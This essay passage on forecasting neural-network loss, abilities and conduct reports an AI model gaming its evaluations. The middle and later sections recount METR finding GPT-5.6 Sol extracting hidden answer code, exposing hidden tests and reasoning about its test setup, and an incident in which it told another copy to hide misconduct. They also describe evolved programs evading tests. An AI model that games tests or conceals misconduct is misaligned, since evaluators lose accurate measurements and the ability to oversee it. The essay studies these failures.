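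A commenter on *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* remarks that he can pause a conventional solver and predict exactly what it will do next, even though he can hardly predict its final answer. A design search differs in this way from Kasparov, whose individual moves an observer cannot predict. In both cases, though, someone who knows what counts as success can predict something about the outcome.

### Loss, abilities and conduct in trained neural networks

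A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training, like evolution, searches for values that improve a score, but it usually uses a gradient method. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that networks should show simplicity bias, with the weights as the inputs and the network's behaviour as the output.

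How well people can forecast the result depends on what they want to know. The easiest thing to forecast is usually the training loss, the score that training reduces. For a language model, it measures how little probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Developers train small models, fit a curve, and extend it to a larger one. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, and E, A and α are constants fitted to the small models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 3.0, then 2.5 with ten times the computing, then 2.25 with a hundred times. The part above 2 halves at each step, so the curve predicts 2.125 with a thousand times. Such forecasts can work because the loss averages over a huge number of similar predictions. They can still fail if the data or the training method changes.

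Particular abilities are harder to forecast, partly because a task can require many steps to go right. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the task, and a small error in forecasting the success rate per step becomes a large error in forecasting the success rate for the whole task.

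Even measuring an ability can be difficult. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

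METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
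|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three robust. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing score. Neither shows whether the model could have done the task honestly, because a cheating attempt doesn't test that. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

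Transformer reports that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both made by Anthropic. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend was evidently a better guide here than the measurement, but METR's judgement can't be used to check the trend because it relied on it.

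Conduct is the hardest of the three to predict in detail. From the cases of the sorting program and the deleted files, an engineer could reasonably have expected a capable model to exploit faults in its tests. It would have been harder to predict how often it would do so, or in which tasks. METR thinks the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of the tasks, so a rate measured with one set of instructions may not apply to another.

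### Where the comparison with engineering designs breaks down

A truss bends the same way under a load whether or not an engineer is measuring it. An AI model that can run programs or send messages, by contrast, changes the situation it will face next, and it may change the test too. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment METR was testing it in. OpenAI's own incident reports included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct.

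Even very simple programs can evolve to behave differently in a test than in use. Charles Ofria wanted to study self-copying programs without letting them get faster at copying themselves. He tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed.

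Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still benefit afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors. These evasions arose without a plan, because mutants that happened to do badly in the test survived it.

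For this reason, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about a model than low vibration is about a truss. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says that ordinary testing before release can't settle this and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR wrote its report under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication, but it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

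A trained model is also used in situations that were not scored in training. The Sandia engineers knew where their table would stand and how the floor would shake, but users of a language model can ask it almost anything. If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and the calculation holds only if the tests come from the same mix of situations as the uses.

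A model's training score may not show what it will do in new situations. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. High-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last. This rule scored as well as real learning during the search, but it stopped working once the researchers put the objects in random order.

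This weakens Yudkowsky's method of prediction for trained networks. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew its goal because they had written the criterion. The developers of a neural network write the training score, but training sets the weights, and several rules may fit the same score. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* notes that a search may find a system that is itself an agent, with goals that may differ from those of the search.

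Unlike a truss, many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misconduct. METR credits OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against this reasoning. Penalising a model for writing down a plan to cheat might remove the written plan without stopping the cheating.
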